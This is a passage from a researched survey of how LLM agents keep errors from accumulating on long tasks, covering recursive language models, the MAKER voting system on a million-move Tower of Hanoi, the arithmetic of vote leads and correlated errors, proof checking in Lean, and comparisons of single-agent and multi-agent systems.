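Compaction can also fail for mechanical reasons. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which the requested summary length did not match the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

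### Keeping the text outside the context

A developer can store the text elsewhere and let the model fetch what it needs, instead of shortening the text. A related method gives each subtask a fresh context. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formalises this as a process in which a model pauses, passes a prompt to a new copy of itself and receives only the answer.

Recursive language models combine the two methods. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The model receives little more than the prompt's length and opening. It writes code to search the text, split it, pass pieces to other model calls and store the results in further variables. Only a short excerpt of any printed output enters the model's own context.

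Two of the tests used prompts that fit easily into GPT-5's context window. In OOLONG, the model must sort a long list of questions by type and answer from the totals. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all pairs of entries that meet a condition, and a list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100.

| Method | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
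| Whole prompt in the context | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt in a variable, no further model calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Prompt in a variable, with further model calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 failed almost completely on the pairs task with a prompt of only 32,000 tokens, so the size of the context window was not the limit. Much of the improvement came from code alone, which can loop over half a million pairs without missing any. The program therefore removes reasoning steps as well as working-memory load. OOLONG is a better test of load because code can't classify its entries by question type. The OOLONG score rose by 20 points when the model could send small pieces to fresh contexts. The compaction scores may be too low because GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, wrote the summaries.

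Ordinary coding agents also benefit from moving the prompt to a file, though not always. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 40 to 48 on OOLONG. OpenCode improved from 32 to 52 with GPT-5 but fell from 36 to 24 with Qwen3-Coder. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) likewise concludes that, where recursion helps, most of the gain comes from processing the text with code.

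A model can also fail at deciding how to divide a problem. On a set of long reasoning problems, the recursive setup raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 37% to 93%, but mathematics fell from 26% to 6% and computer science from 40% to 11%. With hints on how to split the problems, the model scored higher in every subject than it had without the recursive setup, and its overall score reached 65.6%.

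Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reproduced part of this work with 20 questions per condition. Recursion lowered Kimi K2's score on OOLONG from 87% to 60%. On simple lookups, it lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score from 100% to 85% and raised its average time from 3.6 to 89 seconds. DeepSeek's OOLONG score rose from 0% to 42%, but that gain is doubtful because, according to Wang's notes, the model had found the answers in a run scored at 0% but had written them in the wrong format.

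Training may reduce these problems. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on short tasks, with and without the recursive setup. The model trained without the setup often did better on the short tasks but improved less on longer ones, while the gains from training with it carried over to tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Each call in the recursive setup still received a familiar kind of prompt on these longer tasks, which suggests that the plain model struggled with the growing context rather than the individual subtasks.

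### A million moves without an error

Voting is a more direct test of whether errors accumulate, because the model answers the same question several times from the same prompt. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined voting with fresh contexts in a system called MAKER. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, whereas the reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had collapsed at around eight disks.

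MAKER used a separate model call for every move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. Under a standard rule for the puzzle, the smallest disk moves every other turn, and on the turns in between only one move of another disk is legal. The previous move therefore shows what to do next, and the model doesn't have to keep track of its place in the plan.

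With this setup, the error rate per move stayed nearly constant as the number of disks grew. When models wrote the whole list of moves, errors had seemed more frequent in larger puzzles, so much of that increase probably came from tracking the position and the plan. But even at a constant rate of one error per thousand moves, a million-move run without voting would have practically no chance of success.

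For each move, MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded any response that was badly formatted or reached 750 tokens, since long responses were wrong far more often. The final solution had no errors.

The system needed at least three responses per move, or more than 3.1 million in all. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, which they estimate saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Reasoning models were not accurate enough to justify their higher price.

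Cognizant's own account, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), says no single-agent model can achieve this result. However, a single model could write a program like those in Lawsen's test. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to test execution alone.

### The arithmetic of three votes

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its attempts are independent, and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for a vote. A simple majority of three fails when at least two answers are wrong:

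3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

That is about 3 errors per 10,000 steps instead of 100. MAKER's rule is stricter. If p is the accuracy of one answer and k the required lead, the probability that the right answer wins is:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a million steps. It takes 3.06 answers per step on average, because the first three nearly always agree. The table shows the chance of completing a whole task without an error.

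| Rule | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 74% | practically 0% |
| Lead of three | 99.99% | 99.9% | 34% |
| Lead of four | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99% |

At 99% accuracy, a lead of three would probably have failed on the 20-disk puzzle. It was enough for MAKER because GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was closer to one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle.

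Voting also becomes expensive if each answer covers many steps, because two long answers seldom match exactly. In the cost formula by Meyerson and colleagues, with 99% accuracy per step and the same required vote lead, the task costs 2.7 times as much when each call covers 100 steps and about 23,000 times as much when each call covers 1,000.

### When the copies share a mistake

These figures assume that copies of the model make errors independently. Suppose the per-step error rate is still 1%, but one error in ten comes from a step that every copy gets wrong in the same way. Voting can't fix those steps, so the error rate can't fall below 0.1%. A 1,000-step task then succeeds at most 37% of the time, instead of 99.9%.

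Voting can make a hard step less accurate. If a model is right 40% of the time on one step and usually gives the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a four-vote lead lowers that to 16%. One such step in a task of 1,000 steps determines whether the task succeeds, even though it barely changes the average accuracy.

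MAKER encountered a mild form of this problem. In two trial runs on 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in both. If errors were independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the full puzzle. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers counted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those responses reduced these shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds to settle.

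The Tower of Hanoi is a favourable case because its steps are nearly uniform. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that copies of one model given the same prompt often make the same systematic errors. Rewording the prompt or using different models might make errors more independent, but these changes can't help if the models all lack the same skill or receive the same false summary.

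### Steps that a program can check

A reliable checker removes the need for a majority vote. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every logical step. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, with only occasional human advice on priorities. The finished proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

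If each theorem had a 99% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all of them were right would be about 1 in 10¹²⁹. A checker rejects each wrong proof, and the agent tries again. An agent that succeeds once in ten tries needs ten attempts per theorem on average, but the accepted theorems are all correct. Voting works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one, so at that accuracy it would fail if the wrong answers agreed.

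Even with the checker, the agents in the first attempts lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements and shows which results depend on which. An agent could use the graph to choose its next task instead of reconstructing the project's state from its own history. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, where researchers developed Prove2Me, says that agents without the graph lost state and duplicated work. This fits the idea that load caused the early failures, but it is not a controlled test, because Prove2Me also made Lean faster and let agents search for existing results.

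Lean can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement is worth proving, so an agent can spend days on a false lemma. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked each statement before work on it began, and they caught several false ones early. Planning had no checker. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major argument, but the agents finished it that evening.

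Most agentic work has no checker like Lean. A market analysis or a literature search can contain a wrong step that nothing rejects, and the agent then builds on it. Software falls in between, because tests catch some errors but not all. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler for $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, which is a demanding test, but it could still mistranslate other programs.

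Even an incomplete checker can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. Suppose tests catch 90% of wrong steps, never reject a right one, and let the agent retry after each rejection. At 99% accuracy per attempt, about one accepted step in a thousand is wrong, and the 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 687. Running the same tests again won't find the remaining errors, because those tests can't detect them.

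### One agent or several

Dividing a task among several agents can reduce what each one has to read, but the messages between them add more text to read. If six agents each write 1,000 tokens per round and read everything the others write, three rounds add 15,000 tokens to every agent's context.

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, used cognitive load theory to design a system that limits coordination overhead. Its agents share a running summary, and each receives only some of the others' messages. The system helped mainly on tasks that needed heavy reasoning, while on simple instruction-following the overhead outweighed the benefit. The researchers had predicted this pattern, but the two kinds of task also differ in ways other than load.

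A fair comparison must also give single-agent and multi-agent systems the same amount of computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched the number of reasoning tokens across three families of models and found that a single agent did as well as or better than several. They argue on theoretical grounds that passing information through messages can lose some of it but can't add any. They expect several agents to become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly, which is when splitting up the material should relieve a real limit.

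*PACE* (2026) pools 474 comparisons from eight studies that tested multi-agent systems against either many answers from one model or a system with the same budget. The multi-agent system was no better in 74% of the comparisons, and its accuracy was about four points lower on average. Only 114 of the comparisons, from two studies, matched the budgets, and the average difference in those was about one point. The evidence that extra agents reduce accuracy at equal budget is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they seldom help.

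Results also depend on how the task can be divided among agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 configurations with matched computation and reports a gain of 80.8% in the best case. *SPD-RAG* (2026), citing an earlier version of that paper, attributes an almost identical gain to central coordination on tasks that agents can work on in parallel. Results were worse on business workflows with 16 tools, because splitting the token budget left each agent too few tokens to handle the tools. In the earlier version, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central coordinator checked their work before combining it.
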